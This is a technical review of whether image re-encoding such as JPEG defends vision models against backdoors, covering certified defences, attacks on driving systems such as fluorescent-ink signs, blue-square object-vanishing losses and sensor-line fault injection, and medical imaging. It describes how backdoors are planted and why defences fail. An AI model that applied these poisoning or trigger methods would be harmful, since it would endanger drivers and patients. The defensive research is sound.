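(1 − R/N) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/(1 − R/N)) − Δ/σ ) > ½

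where Δ is the size of the change to the test image and σ the strength of the noise. The table applies this to 100 models when the winning class has 95% of the votes.

| Changes to the training data | Largest certified change to the test image |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 σ |
| 10 | 1.45 σ |
| 30 | 0.90 σ |
| 40 | 0.42 σ |
| 45 | 0 |

This certificate no longer requires the trigger to be harmless to a clean model, but it limits the trigger's size in the test image. The researchers tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 models for CIFAR-10. They also certified training with noisy gradients instead of voting, which requires many complete training runs to estimate the probabilities.

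### Guaranteed detection

A buyer who receives a finished model can't add noise to its training data or split that data into groups. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a detector that such a buyer can use. It is guaranteed to raise an alarm for certain backdoors, and it needs a small set of clean images but not the training set.

The detector takes one correctly classified image from each class, makes 1,024 copies of it with random noise added, and records the label the model gives each copy. In a clean model, noisy images of different classes tend to receive different labels. In a model with a backdoor, each image is close to a triggered version that the model assigns to the target class, so noise makes images of every class more likely to receive that label. The detector averages the label frequencies over all classes and takes the share of the most common label.

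To decide whether this share is suspiciously high, the buyer trains up to 100 small-scale clean models and calculates the same number for each. The alarm threshold s lies near the top of their range. The detector must raise an alarm if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

Here Δ is the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the chosen images, σ is the strength of the noise, and π is the lowest probability, across the chosen images, that a triggered image still goes to the target class after the noise is added. With s = 0.3, the guarantee covers triggers with Δ up to 1.8σ if π = 0.9, but only up to 0.5σ if π = 0.5. Small, reliable triggers, which are the best ones for an attacker, are therefore the easiest to detect with a guarantee.

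Xiang and colleagues created 50 backdoors per dataset, using random patterns with a size of at most 0.75.

| Test set | Detection guaranteed | Detected | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

The guarantee was much weaker for visible patches because they change the image more. It covered 15% of the patch backdoors on GTSRB and 25% on CIFAR-10, although the detector caught 90% and 75% of them in practice. With the same setting, the detector also raised false alarms for a quarter of the clean CIFAR-10 models.

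If the detector flags nothing, a buyer can conclude only that the model has no backdoor of the kind the guarantee covers. That result doesn't certify that the model is clean, because the buyer doesn't know Δ or π for an unknown trigger.

### How large is a compression trigger?

The smoothing and detection certificates depend on the size of the change, so their usefulness against compression triggers depends on how much compression alters an image. Li, Chen and Chen report a PSNR of 37.4 dB for their compressed and poisoned images, which corresponds to a typical error of 3.4 levels per colour value. An error this small is invisible, but the L2 norm combines the errors across thousands of values.

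| Image size | Every value off by one level | Typical error of 3.4 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 64×64 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| 224×224 | 1.5 | 5.2 |

Even an error of one level throughout a 32×32 image is more than twice the trigger size in the RAB experiments. An attack with fifty poisoned images, each changed by 0.75, gives a total of 5.3 in the RAB formula, but with σ = 0.2 and 1,000 models that all agree, the highest total the formula can certify is about 0.49.

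More noise would raise the limit but damage the images. In the combined method, certifying a test-image change of 1.5 alongside ten changes to the training data would require noise with a σ of about 1, which is as large as the whole range from black to white.

The detection certificate comes closer, since its experiments included changes up to 0.75. A mild compression trigger in a 32×32 image might be this small, but it would also have to still work under the noise. For CIFAR-10, the detector's default method set σ = 1.14 for each colour value, whereas a change of 0.75 spread evenly over the image is only 0.014 per value. A model can still recognise a fixed pattern under such noise by combining many pixels, but compression marks are harder to recognise this way because they differ from image to image.

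Xiang and colleagues say that their detector cannot detect or certify some subtle triggers of this kind, such as WaNet's bending. They found that WaNet's success rate dropped quickly when they added mild noise to incoming images and took a majority vote. This defence might also work against compression marks, but they did not test it. Li, Chen and Chen's uneven-quality trigger seems more resistant to noise, because it still succeeded every time after they added enough to reduce clean accuracy to 87%.

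*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) argues that, in general, a certificate for one measure of change doesn't protect against attacks designed for another. JPEG is a good example because its designers wanted errors to be hard to see, not small in L2 norm. Of the certificates above, only voting avoids this problem, but it covers only a few altered images.

### Certificates with re-encoding inside

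A defender who re-encodes images can still use these certificates. In the voting method, the defender can re-encode every training image before sorting the images into groups. Altering one original image still alters only one re-encoded image, so the proof holds as long as the software always produces the same output for the same input. Re-encoding might make the models agree more often by weakening a trigger, which would increase the guarantee for some test images, but it might also reduce agreement by removing useful detail.

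Smoothing requires no assumptions about the model or the training method, so the defender can add a JPEG step. If the defender adds the noise before compressing, the compression counts as part of the training method and the certificate applies to the original images. If the defender compresses first, the certificate covers only changes measured in the compressed images. Rounding can enlarge a small change to a whole quantisation step, so a trigger within the limit before compression may exceed it afterwards.

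In both cases, the guarantee comes from the voting or the noise. None of these proofs uses the fact that JPEG erases some changes.

### Putting JPEG into a verifier

A neural-network verifier takes a finished model, an image and a limit on how much the image may change, then searches within that limit for an altered version that the model labels differently. If it proves that there is none, no change within the limit can alter the model's label for that image.

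Most of JPEG is easy to describe to such a program. The colour conversion and the DCT only multiply and add. For rounding, the verifier introduces a whole number k for each coefficient c with quantisation step q, and requires

−q/2 ≤ c − k·q ≤ q/2

The decoded coefficient is k·q. When the original coefficient lies exactly halfway between two multiples of q, the constraints allow rounding either way, so the verifier may consider an output that the real codec never produces. This could cause a false alarm but not a false proof. Modelling the decoder's pixel rounding requires more integer variables, and modelling clipping to the range from 0 to 255 requires binary variables to show which case applies.

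*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of description for neural networks that round their internal values to save memory. It needs at most four constraints per neuron, which it passes to a standard solver for whole-number problems. It was about a hundred times faster than the best earlier method. QVIP doesn't include JPEG, but adding it would be a natural extension.

The difficulty is size. The networks that Zhang and colleagues verified had fewer than 900 neurons, and 784 of those only held the pixels of a 28×28 image. A ResNet-18 calculates hundreds of thousands of internal values for each image. JPEG would add many more unknowns, as the next table shows for images with colour at half resolution.

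| Image size | Whole numbers for coefficients | Whole numbers for decoded colour values |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 1,536 | 3,072 |
| 224×224 | 75,264 | 150,528 |

Each coefficient that could round to two different values doubles the number of combinations. With 100 such coefficients, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but their running time can still grow exponentially with the number of these coefficients.

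Strong compression could make verification easier, because the verifier can leave out every coefficient that no permitted change can push across a rounding boundary. If no coefficients were left, running the model once would complete the proof.

A proof of this kind would cover one model, one image and one limit on how much the image changes. Compression triggers would usually change the image by more than any limit small enough to verify. If the codec and setting are known, however, the tester can compress the image and see whether the label changes, without using a verifier.

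## Does re-encoding protect the vision systems of self-driving cars?

In two published tests on road tasks, JPEG compression failed to stop backdoors whose triggers were coloured marks on objects. Compression triggers pose a different problem because a car's onboard model usually receives raw camera frames, even if it was trained on images that lost detail to compression. No published study appears to have tested a compression trigger on a complete driving system.

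### Where driving images lose detail

Cameras in autonomous vehicles generally have no built-in codec. *AdaptAV* (2026), which presents a way to update a car's vision models with help from the cloud, puts the output of a single full-HD camera at about 1.4 gigabits per second. A short cable can carry that much to the onboard computer, but it is too much for a mobile network. The system therefore compresses the frames with H.264, a common lossy video codec, before sending them, which cuts the data by more than 98%.

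Remote driving, in which a person or a server takes over from a distance, also depends on mobile networks. In *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026) measured upload speeds on American 5G networks. Almost 70% of their measurements were below 10 megabits per second, while one car's sensors can need several hundred.

Storage is another reason to compress. Sakthi, Kerofsky and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm write in *Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception Tasks* (2024) that driving recordings add up to exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and that companies must keep them for more than ten years. Lossless compression doesn't save enough space. They add that a model trained on compressed recordings generally runs on uncompressed frames.

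nuScenes, a large public dataset of street scenes, stores its images as JPEGs. According to Scale, a data-labelling company, the recording system converts the raw sensor data to colour images and then compresses them. *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) adds that the makers cropped the top 300 rows of pixels from every image.

| Stage | Form of the images |
|---|---|
| Camera to onboard model | usually raw frames |
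| Car to cloud or remote operator | lossy, for example H.264 |
| Long-term storage of recordings | lossy video, for example H.264 or H.265 |
| nuScenes | JPEG |
| GTSRB | lossless |

### When training images and live images differ

Sakthi and colleagues measured how training an object detector on compressed images affects its performance on uncompressed ones. They trained the detector, which draws boxes around objects and names them, on 5,762 images from fisheye cameras on cars. They compressed images with H.265, using a setting that runs from 0 to 51, where higher numbers mean stronger compression. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which rises when it finds more objects and places the boxes more accurately.

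The score hardly changed when the training images were compressed at a setting of 20. At 30 it fell by 1.1 points from 37.9, with a larger loss near the edges of the picture, where a fisheye lens bends objects most. On test images compressed at 40, a detector trained on uncompressed images scored 33.3, and one trained on images compressed at 30 scored 34.0. The researchers conclude that the second detector learned the artefacts from its training images. But the gain is small, and the detector may instead have learned to rely less on fine detail.

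The opposite mismatch occurs when a detector trained on uncompressed images receives compressed ones, as in remote driving. In *Robust Deep Neural Object Detection and Segmentation for Automotive Driving Scenario*, Fischer, Blum and colleagues (2021) added compressed street scenes to the training data, which raised precision on compressed images by up to 3.68 percentage points.

Neither mismatch creates a backdoor by itself, because marks that every training image carries don't predict any label. A compression trigger needs a mix of compressed and raw training images, with one kind linked to a false label. The table applies this to a car.

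| Most training images | Falsely labelled images | Live frames | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw | compressed | raw | backdoor stays dormant |
| raw | compressed | compressed | backdoor affects every frame |
| compressed | raw | raw | backdoor affects every frame |
| compressed | raw | compressed | backdoor stays dormant |

If a car's vision system processes raw live frames, an attacker using a backdoor that responds to compression would have to get compression artefacts into the camera's view. Printing a compressed picture on a sign would probably not work, because the size and angle of the 8×8 blocks would change as the car moved.

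The same model could be more vulnerable if it also ran on a remote operator's server. It would work normally on raw frames in the car but fail on the server, where it would receive frames compressed for transmission. Testing the model only on raw frames would not reveal this failure.

In the third row, the trigger is the absence of compression. Such a trigger could also arise by accident, for example if most pictures of a rare object came from a simulator that saved them losslessly while everything else came from compressed recordings. The model might then detect that object too often on the road. A test drive would probably reveal a strong effect, but a test on stored recordings might not.

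Developers can remove the mismatch by compressing the training images and live frames in the same way, but this loses detail. In their remote-driving study, Zhang and colleagues compressed camera images with Motion JPEG, which encodes each video frame separately. Detection became steadily less precise as compression increased, with the largest declines for pedestrians and motorcycles. They tested only 81 samples from nuScenes, each with images from six cameras. Those images were already JPEGs, so the experiment measured the effect of a second compression, not the full loss compared with raw frames.

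*Distributed Learning and Inference with Compressed Images* (2020) proposes repairing the compressed training images with a generative network instead. This adds no work for the car's computer, but the network has to generate the missing detail and may leave artefacts of its own.

### Ink, coloured squares and backpacks

Backdoor attacks on road tasks usually rely on a trigger that a camera can photograph. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) painted a heart on traffic signs in fluorescent ink. The ink is transparent in ordinary light and turns red under an ultraviolet lamp, so an attacker can switch the trigger on as a particular car approaches. The attacker also trains the model and publishes it for others to download.

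The researchers trained two object detectors and two vision-language models to mistake signs with a glowing heart for stop signs. They tested the models on 104 iPhone photographs of real signs, taken from five metres away. As a defence, they compressed all the images, including the training images, with JPEG.

| Model | Success without JPEG | Success with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 100% | 100% |
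| YOLOv11 (detector) | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (vision-language) | 100% | 100% |
| MiniGPT-4 (vision-language) | 96.2% | 96.2% |

The apparent increase for YOLOv11 amounts to a single photograph. Yuan and colleagues don't give the JPEG quality or the effect on clean accuracy, so stronger compression might still help. But the size of the heart makes this unlikely at any useful quality. Their formula for the largest heart that fits on every common shape of sign makes it one sixth as wide as a square sign, or 10 cm on the 60 cm signs in the test. If the sign is 100 pixels wide in the image, the heart is about 17 pixels wide, or two JPEG blocks. Most of its colour is therefore in low frequencies, which JPEG preserves.

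Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, varied the JPEG quality. Their trigger is a small blue square on an object, from 4 to 24 pixels wide. One version of the attack makes the detector give the object a false label, and another makes the object disappear from the results. The attacker again controls the training and adds a penalty to the loss:

P = −log(1 − σ(z − τ))

Here z is the detector's score for the true class of an object with the trigger, τ is a threshold, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is close to zero when the score is well below the threshold and keeps growing as the score rises above it. Training therefore teaches the detector not to recognise the object when the blue square is present.

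The attack succeeded 94% to 98% of the time on photographs of traffic signs, with the square in a fixed position, against the two detectors that the researchers later tested with JPEG compression. When they compressed the incoming images but not the training images, no quality setting greatly reduced the attack's success without also greatly reducing detection accuracy on clean images. The best compromise for the false-label attack was a quality of 25, where the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time and the detectors found the true class for fewer than 45% of the objects with the trigger.

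The results for disappearing objects are harder to interpret, because strong compression makes detectors miss objects even without a backdoor. Comparing the backdoored detector with a clean one at the same compression quality would show how much of the attack's remaining success comes from the backdoor.

Dunnett and colleagues also found that poisoned data alone often produced unreliable backdoors in detectors. With an older attack that only alters data, Faster R-CNN reported the false class for 96% of triggered traffic signs but still reported the true class for 86%, so it often gave the same sign two labels. The compression trigger of Yang and colleagues also needs only altered data, so it may not work as well on a detector as on an image classifier.

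Everyday objects can be triggers too. In *Natural Occlusion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) poisoned training data so that detectors overlooked pedestrians partly covered by a backpack. The attack succeeded 75% of the time on one set of street scenes and 97% on another, but failed in a physical test when the person turned by 90 degrees. Adding noise to the images reduced its success by only about 9% on average. The researchers did not test re-encoding, but JPEG compression would probably not remove a trigger as large as a backpack.

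### A trigger between the sensor and the computer

An attacker with access to the car's wiring can add a trigger before any encoder receives the image. Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack*, did this with a Raspberry Pi (a small hobby computer) and its camera. They attached a device to the lines that carry image data from the sensor and briefly overpowered the signal, which overwrote part of the raw data and left a coloured mark in the top-left corner of the picture.

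To create the backdoor, the researchers added a simulated version of the mark to 2,000 of the 39,209 GTSRB training images and labelled them as speed limits of 120 km/h. They then photographed 420 other signs while the device was active. The attack success rate is 91% in the paper's results and 92% in its conclusion. The abstract has 83%, but this figure seems to have been swapped with the accuracy on ordinary images. When the researchers printed the mark on the pictures instead, only 11% of the attacks succeeded, because the mark's position in the photograph varied.

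The experiments did not include re-encoding, but it would probably leave this mark intact. The mark covers 80×80 pixels of the original frame, or 10×10 JPEG blocks. The software then shrinks the frame to a tenth of its width and height, so each remaining pixel combines information from about a hundred original ones, and JPEG changes such averages very little.

Oyama and colleagues recommend a message authentication code instead. The sensor calculates a short code from the image and a secret key, and the computer checks that the code matches the image it receives. Re-encoding changes the pixels, so the check has to come before any re-encoding. The check would expose tampering on the cable but not ink on a sign, because the sensor would record the ink as part of the scene.

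### From single images to a moving car

The two JPEG tests used single images, whereas cars record video. The video standards H.264 and H.265 predict parts of a frame from other frames and store the differences. The same picture can therefore have different artefacts depending on the frames before it, so the JPEG results may not apply to video.

Even the H.265 experiments of Sakthi and colleagues provide little evidence about this for cars, because their vehicle images were at least a second apart, too far for prediction between frames to work well. They also used video from fixed traffic cameras, where prediction raised the compression ratio from 14.5 to 88.6 at a setting of 30. The researchers call for a public dataset of fisheye video from moving cars at 15 or 30 frames per second.

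A wrong answer on one image also doesn't necessarily change how a car drives. A driving system can follow an object over many frames and combine camera images with data from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. In the FIGhost experiments, the attack succeeded far less often when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. At 50 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds, or 17 frames at the nuScenes rate of 12 per second. To judge the danger, a test would need to measure how many of those frames the model gets wrong and whether the car brakes.

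The closest work on compression and driving may be that of Yu and colleagues, who tampered with a codec and caused a model to mislabel street scenes. The trigger was a pattern added to the image, not compression artefacts.

### What the road-vehicle standard covers

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), from the international standards body ISO and usually called ISO/PAS 8800, applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish before a full standard.

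ISO's description of the document covers the whole life of an AI system. It does not mention compression, but re-encoding would fit under several of its topics. The table's questions are examples of how a carmaker might apply those topics.

| Topic in ISO's description | Question about re-encoding |
|---|---|
| Data quality and completeness | Do some labels appear mainly with one codec or setting? |
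| Tools used to support AI | Does a software update change the encoder's output? |
| Verification and validation | How accurate is the model on raw and on re-encoded frames? |
| Control and mitigation of failures | What happens if the encoder fails or skips a frame? |

Guidance on datasets supports the same conclusion. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process in line with ISO/PAS 8800 for collecting, labelling, selecting and maintaining data, with a safety analysis to find hazards. Re-encoding stored recordings changes every image in the dataset, so that analysis could reasonably include it. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from Britain's national standards body, BSI, applies parts of the specification to an object detector and could serve as a model for such work.

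ISO says that its document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, so it may offer none for a learned codec that prepares training images outside the car. If the same codec processed live frames on board, it would be part of the vehicle's AI, and the carmaker would have to include it in the safety case.

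## Does re-encoding make medical image AI safer or less reliable?

Mild re-encoding usually changes the accuracy of medical models only slightly, but strong compression makes them miss disease. Even an invisible second compression leaves marks that a model can detect. The security gain is harder to estimate because the main studies of medical compression measured accuracy, not resistance to backdoors.

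### How medical images come to be compressed twice

Hospitals store most scans in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), a standard that keeps an image together with information about the patient and the scan. DICOM allows both lossless and lossy compression, so the format alone doesn't show whether an image has lost detail.

Pathology slides are the largest medical images. Chen, Janowczyk and Madabhushi (2020), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning*, calculate that a slide of 200,000×200,000 pixels would take up more than 120 gigabytes uncompressed. Scanners therefore compress slides as they save them. The breast cancer slides in that study had a default JPEG quality of 70.

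Many scanners save slides in the manufacturer's own format, and a hospital may later convert them to DICOM. Some converters copy the compressed data unchanged into a new file, which loses nothing. Others decode the image and compress it again. David, a contributor to an online discussion of DICOM, advises users to switch on a converter's lossless mode and compare the decoded pixels before and after conversion. He adds that slides that were never compressed are hard to find, even for testing.

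Researchers often add another round of encoding. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, a review from July 2026, notes that many studies cut patches out of slides and save them as JPEG or PNG, so the artefacts depend on the quality setting each team chose. Exporting a radiology scan to an ordinary JPEG also reduces it to 256 levels of brightness. *Conversion of dicom image format to jpeg or png or bmp*, a discussion on a forum for medical imaging software, warns that this is too few for most medical images and that the export drops the spacing and order of the slices.

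### Pathology slides that went through JPEG twice

Mayer, Fliedner and colleagues (2025), in *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance*, measured how a second compression affected pathology models. They used slides of bladder, ovarian and prostate tissue from a hospital in Frankfurt, which the scanner had saved in MRXS, a manufacturer's format, with JPEG at quality 80. The researchers converted each slide to DICOM with two programs. SlideMaster, the manufacturer's converter, compressed the images again at quality 80. The open-source wsidicomizer used its default quality of 90, which made the files larger than the originals.

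A pathologist and several scientists compared original and converted tiles side by side on a monitor and saw no difference. The researchers then trained four networks to tell the two apart. One was a ResNet-18, and the other three were foundation models, large networks that other teams had already trained on tissue images. The accuracy was up to 99.5%, according to an abstract of the study under a slightly different title, *Lossy DICOM conversion can harm AI performance* (2025).

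At the lower of two resolutions, none of the foundation models could separate SlideMaster's bladder or ovarian tiles from the originals. Tiles from wsidicomizer were about 20% easier to recognise on average, even though their quality setting was higher. This fits the forensic results on double compression, where a milder second compression nearly always left traces.

The versions differed in more than compression. MRXS files contain overlapping tiles, which software has to stitch together. SlideMaster did this differently from OpenSlide, the library the researchers used to read the originals, so the seams could have helped a network tell the versions apart. But wsidicomizer also relies on OpenSlide, and its tiles were the easiest to recognise. This suggests that the second compression was the main clue, at least at full resolution. At the lower resolution, the two converters also seem to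 shrink the images in different ways.

To find out whether the difference affected diagnosis, Mayer and colleagues trained models to separate cancerous from healthy tissue. The training slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection from many hospitals. The researchers tested the models on the Frankfurt slides before and after conversion, using 64 combinations of training set, resolution and network, with 50 training runs for each. Conversion made a statistically significant difference in five combinations (8%), mainly those with few training slides. In the worst case, accuracy fell by about 4% and AUROC by 0.07. In some of the others, conversion improved the result.

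They also trained models on either the original or the converted slides and tested them on TCGA. The difference was significant in only two of 24 combinations, and in both, the models trained on converted slides did slightly better. But the 50 runs in each comparison reused the same slides, including just 17 of bladder tissue from Frankfurt, so they capture variation between training runs better than variation between patients.

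A trigger or shortcut depends on a difference that a network can detect. If most converted slides in a training set had the same diagnosis, a model could learn to treat conversion as a sign of that diagnosis. Mayer and colleagues did not test this, and their study involved no attack.

A model may detect compression history more reliably from a whole slide than from a single tile. If it recognised converted tiles 70% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 41 tiles from one slide would be right more than 99% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, because the tiles share a scanner and a stain, but a slide can supply thousands of tiles. The 32×32 images in most backdoor experiments offer far less evidence of compression history.

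### How much compression diagnostic models tolerate

*Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate* (Kohzai, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial software for detecting nodules, which are small round growths, in chest X-rays. All 335 patients had undergone surgery for a nodule, and 300 of the nodules were malignant. The researchers used a wavelet codec to compress the X-rays to a tenth and a fiftieth of their original size.

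| Compression | Nodules found | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 188 | 56.1% | 13% |
| 10:1 | 184 | 54.9% | 13% |
| 50:1 | 175 | 52.2% | 10% |

The loss was statistically significant at 50:1 but not at 10:1. At 50:1, the software found 13 fewer malignant nodules than it did without compression, and the same number of benign ones.

False alarms also became rarer at 50:1. A general drop in the software's confidence could explain both changes, because the researchers kept its decision threshold at the default. If so, a lower threshold might recover some of the missed nodules, but it would also bring back false alarms. AuntMinnieEurope's *Lossy image compression affects CAD performance* (2011) reports that stronger compression led to fewer correct detections and more false ones in an older system, a pattern that changing the threshold could not fix.

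Kohzai and colleagues could learn little about how compression affects detection of the faintest nodules. Even without compression, the software found only eight of the 46 ground-glass nodules, which look like hazy patches, and it found seven at each compression level. Compression could cause a more sensitive program to miss more of them.

Outlining a tumour requires finer detail than detecting one. Ji, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*, trained four networks to mark tumour tissue on 86 lung cancer slides, then tested them on tiles compressed with JPEG 2000. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient:

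Dice = 2 · |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

P is the set of pixels the model marks as tumour, G is the set pathologists marked, and a perfect match scores 1. In the table, SegFormer is a transformer, a network that relates all parts of an image to one another. The other three are convolutional networks, which build up their output from small neighbourhoods of pixels.

| Compression | SegFormer | MobileNetV3 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
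|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.768 | 0.759 |
| 5:1 | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.768 | 0.759 |
| 10:1 | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.757 | 0.745 |
| 20:1 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.724 | 0.717 |
| 40:1 | 0.604 | 0.770 | 0.620 | 0.650 |
| 80:1 | 0.546 | 0.749 | 0.546 | 0.591 |

Compression at 5:1 had almost no effect, and at 10:1 the scores fell by 0.01 to 0.02. Ji and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks withstand compression better than transformers. SegFormer did lose the most at every level, but it was the only transformer they tested, and at 80:1 ResNet-50 had fallen to the same score. MobileNetV3's advantage over the other convolutional networks was at least as striking.

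All four networks had trained on losslessly saved tiles, so the experiment shows what happens when a hospital starts compressing images for an existing model. Training on compressed tiles might have reduced the performance loss. The baseline tiles had probably lost some detail already, because they came from scanner files and most scanners use lossy compression.

Some models tolerate far stronger compression. In *Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification* (Jo, Choi and colleagues, 2021), a small network trained and tested at the same compression ratio separated malignant from other mammograms with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 at every ratio up to 5,000:1. The AUROC dropped to 0.81 at 10,000:1 and 0.78 at 11,000:1. Fine detail can hardly survive at 5,000:1, so this network must have relied mostly on large features. The result is therefore weak evidence about how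 compression would affect a better model that uses small specks of calcium or the edges of a tumour.

Jo and colleagues also tested networks on images compressed at a different ratio from the training images. On mammograms compressed at 10,000:1, a network trained on uncompressed images scored 0.73, compared with 0.81 for one trained at that ratio. For pathology, Mayer and colleagues cite *Deep Learning on Lossily Compressed Pathology Images* (2022) as evidence that compressing images differently in training and use can have severe effects.

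The limits range from about 10:1 for tumour outlines to 5,000:1 for a simple mammogram classifier. Chen and colleagues found a limit of roughly 20:1 to 25:1 for three other pathology tasks, again with JPEG 2000. A hospital can't apply a safe ratio from one task to another.

### Compression that differs by tissue or by hospital

Compression can correlate with the label in medical data, as it does in datasets of generated images. Ignatov and Malivenko (2024), in *NCT-CRC-HE*, examined a popular set of 100,000 training patches from colorectal tissue, divided into nine classes. The patches are TIFF files, but visible JPEG artefacts show that they had been JPEG-compressed first. From the artefacts, the researchers estimate a JPEG quality between 30 and 60 for many patches of fat and empty background, and above 70 for dead tissue debris and normal mucosa. An audit of the file properties would miss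 this because every patch has the same format and size.

Ignatov and Malivenko warn that a few simple filters could detect these artefacts, but they did not measure how much any model depends on them. Colour was an even easier clue. A simple classifier using only the average red, green and blue of each patch was right 53.8% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. It reached 82.2% with a full colour histogram. High accuracy on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to recognise tissue.

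Slides in TCGA contain signs of which hospital submitted them. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify the hospital from the slide. The average AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. A model given only the patients' clinical data averaged 0.623, so most of the signal came from the images. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) reports a similar result for more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained to classify cancers identified the correct institution for over 86% of slides.

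Hospitals treat different patients, so if one hospital submits mostly advanced cancers, a model can predict the stage by recognising the hospital. Howard and colleagues measured this effect by comparing two ways of dividing the data. In ordinary cross-validation, slides from one hospital can appear in both the training and the test data. In their alternative, all of a hospital's slides go into either the training or the test data, and an optimisation program chooses the split that best balances the outcome being predicted.

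Keeping each hospital's images together lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.069 across 58 characteristics. Of the 56 that had seemed predictable, 20 no longer were. In breast cancer patients, the AUROC for predicting genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to chance. Features that a pathologist can see, such as tumour grade, mostly remained predictable.

Compression is one possible part of a hospital's signature, along with staining, scanners and the patients themselves. Howard and colleagues cite another study in which JPEG quality strongly distorted classification in TCGA, but they did not test whether their own networks used JPEG quality. They consider staining the main cause because slides arranged by the network's internal features ran from one stain colour to the other, though they acknowledge that staining and JPEG artefacts may vary together. The networks could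 still identify hospitals after colour correction, with an average AUROC above 0.85 for every method they tried.

A correction of the model's internal features worked much better. Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*, describe each feature value Y as

Y = α + γ + δ · ε

where α is the feature's overall average, γ is a shift particular to the hospital, δ is a hospital-specific scale, and ε is the remaining variation. The method estimates γ and δ for each hospital and removes them. This reduced the AUROC for recognising the hospital from more than 0.95 to about 0.5 for most models. A genetic marker with a known effect on tissue remained as predictable as before, at 0.669 compared with 0.667.

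The correction applies the same shift and scale to all of a hospital's slides, so it would remove compression marks that they all share. It would be much less effective against a poisoner who re-encodes only a few of them. Keeping each hospital's slides together in testing would also miss the poisoner's trigger if the test slides came from an honest hospital, because they would never contain it.

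### Hidden JPEG compression in MRI data

Re-encoding can also improve test results while the images get worse. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Implicit data crimes* for algorithms that shorten MRI scans. An MRI scanner measures the spatial frequencies of an image. To save time, it can measure only some of them while an algorithm fills in the rest. Developers often test such algorithms on finished images from public databases. They calculate the frequencies of an image, discard some, reconstruct the image and compare the result with the image they started from.

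If a public image has been through JPEG, much of the detail that is hardest to reconstruct is already lost. The reference image lacks it too, so the measured error doesn't include the loss. Shimron and colleagues started from raw measurements, compressed the images themselves, and trained and tested three algorithms at each quality setting. With a quarter of the frequencies available, compression at quality 20 lowered the measured error by 15% to 39%, although the pictures looked worse. In one example at quality 75, the error fell by 30% with no visible change. Networks trained on JPEG data did worse on uncompressed data, which is what a scanner produces.

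A hospital that re-encodes both its training images and its incoming images, as the defence against compression triggers requires, could run into the same problem. If experts draw the outlines on re-encoded images, they may miss the same faint edge as the model, and the test score will not show the error. A test will still reveal lost accuracy when the correct answer comes from a biopsy.

### Backdoors in medical models

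*FIBA* (2021) presents a backdoor attack designed for medical images. Like the later FreqDoor attack, it changes only the strengths of an image's frequencies, which preserves the anatomy. The attack worked on three medical tasks and can target models that classify a whole image or label each pixel. According to *FIBA*, such an attack could happen when a hospital hands patient data to an outside company for training, or when several hospitals train a model together without pooling their data.

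JPEG compression may not reliably remove such a trigger, since FreqDoor often survived it in a test on photographs. This evidence is only indirect, because medical images and models differ from those tested.

In *FIBA*, the attacker adds the trigger pattern, and the conversion study had no attacker, so neither shows whether compression marks alone would work as a trigger in a clinical model. This is worth testing because hospitals routinely convert whole archives, which could activate a backdoor without any action by the attacker. The failure would also be hard to notice if the attacker chose "no cancer" as the target class. If five in 1,000 people at a screening clinic have cancer, a model that labels everyone healthy is right 99.5% of the time.

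Counting the patients the model flags would expose the failure, however. If the model normally flags 100 of every 1,000 patients for a closer look, it would flag almost none after a conversion that activated the backdoor. Before converting its archive, a hospital can check for this by running the model on the same few hundred images in both formats.

### What the guidelines cover

Radiology societies publish maximum compression ratios. For mammograms, Jo and colleagues list 15:1 in the United Kingdom, 20:1 in Germany and 25:1 in Canada. Across X-rays, CT and MRI, the recommendations range from 3:1 to 50:1. Most of the research on these limits tested whether radiologists could see a difference or still make the diagnosis, so it doesn't establish how much compression software can handle. Kohzai and colleagues found that a ratio at the top of the 3:1 to 50:1 range was too high for the nodule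 software they tested. Ji and colleagues write that pathology can't simply adopt the radiology limits, because its diagnoses depend on finer textures and on colour.

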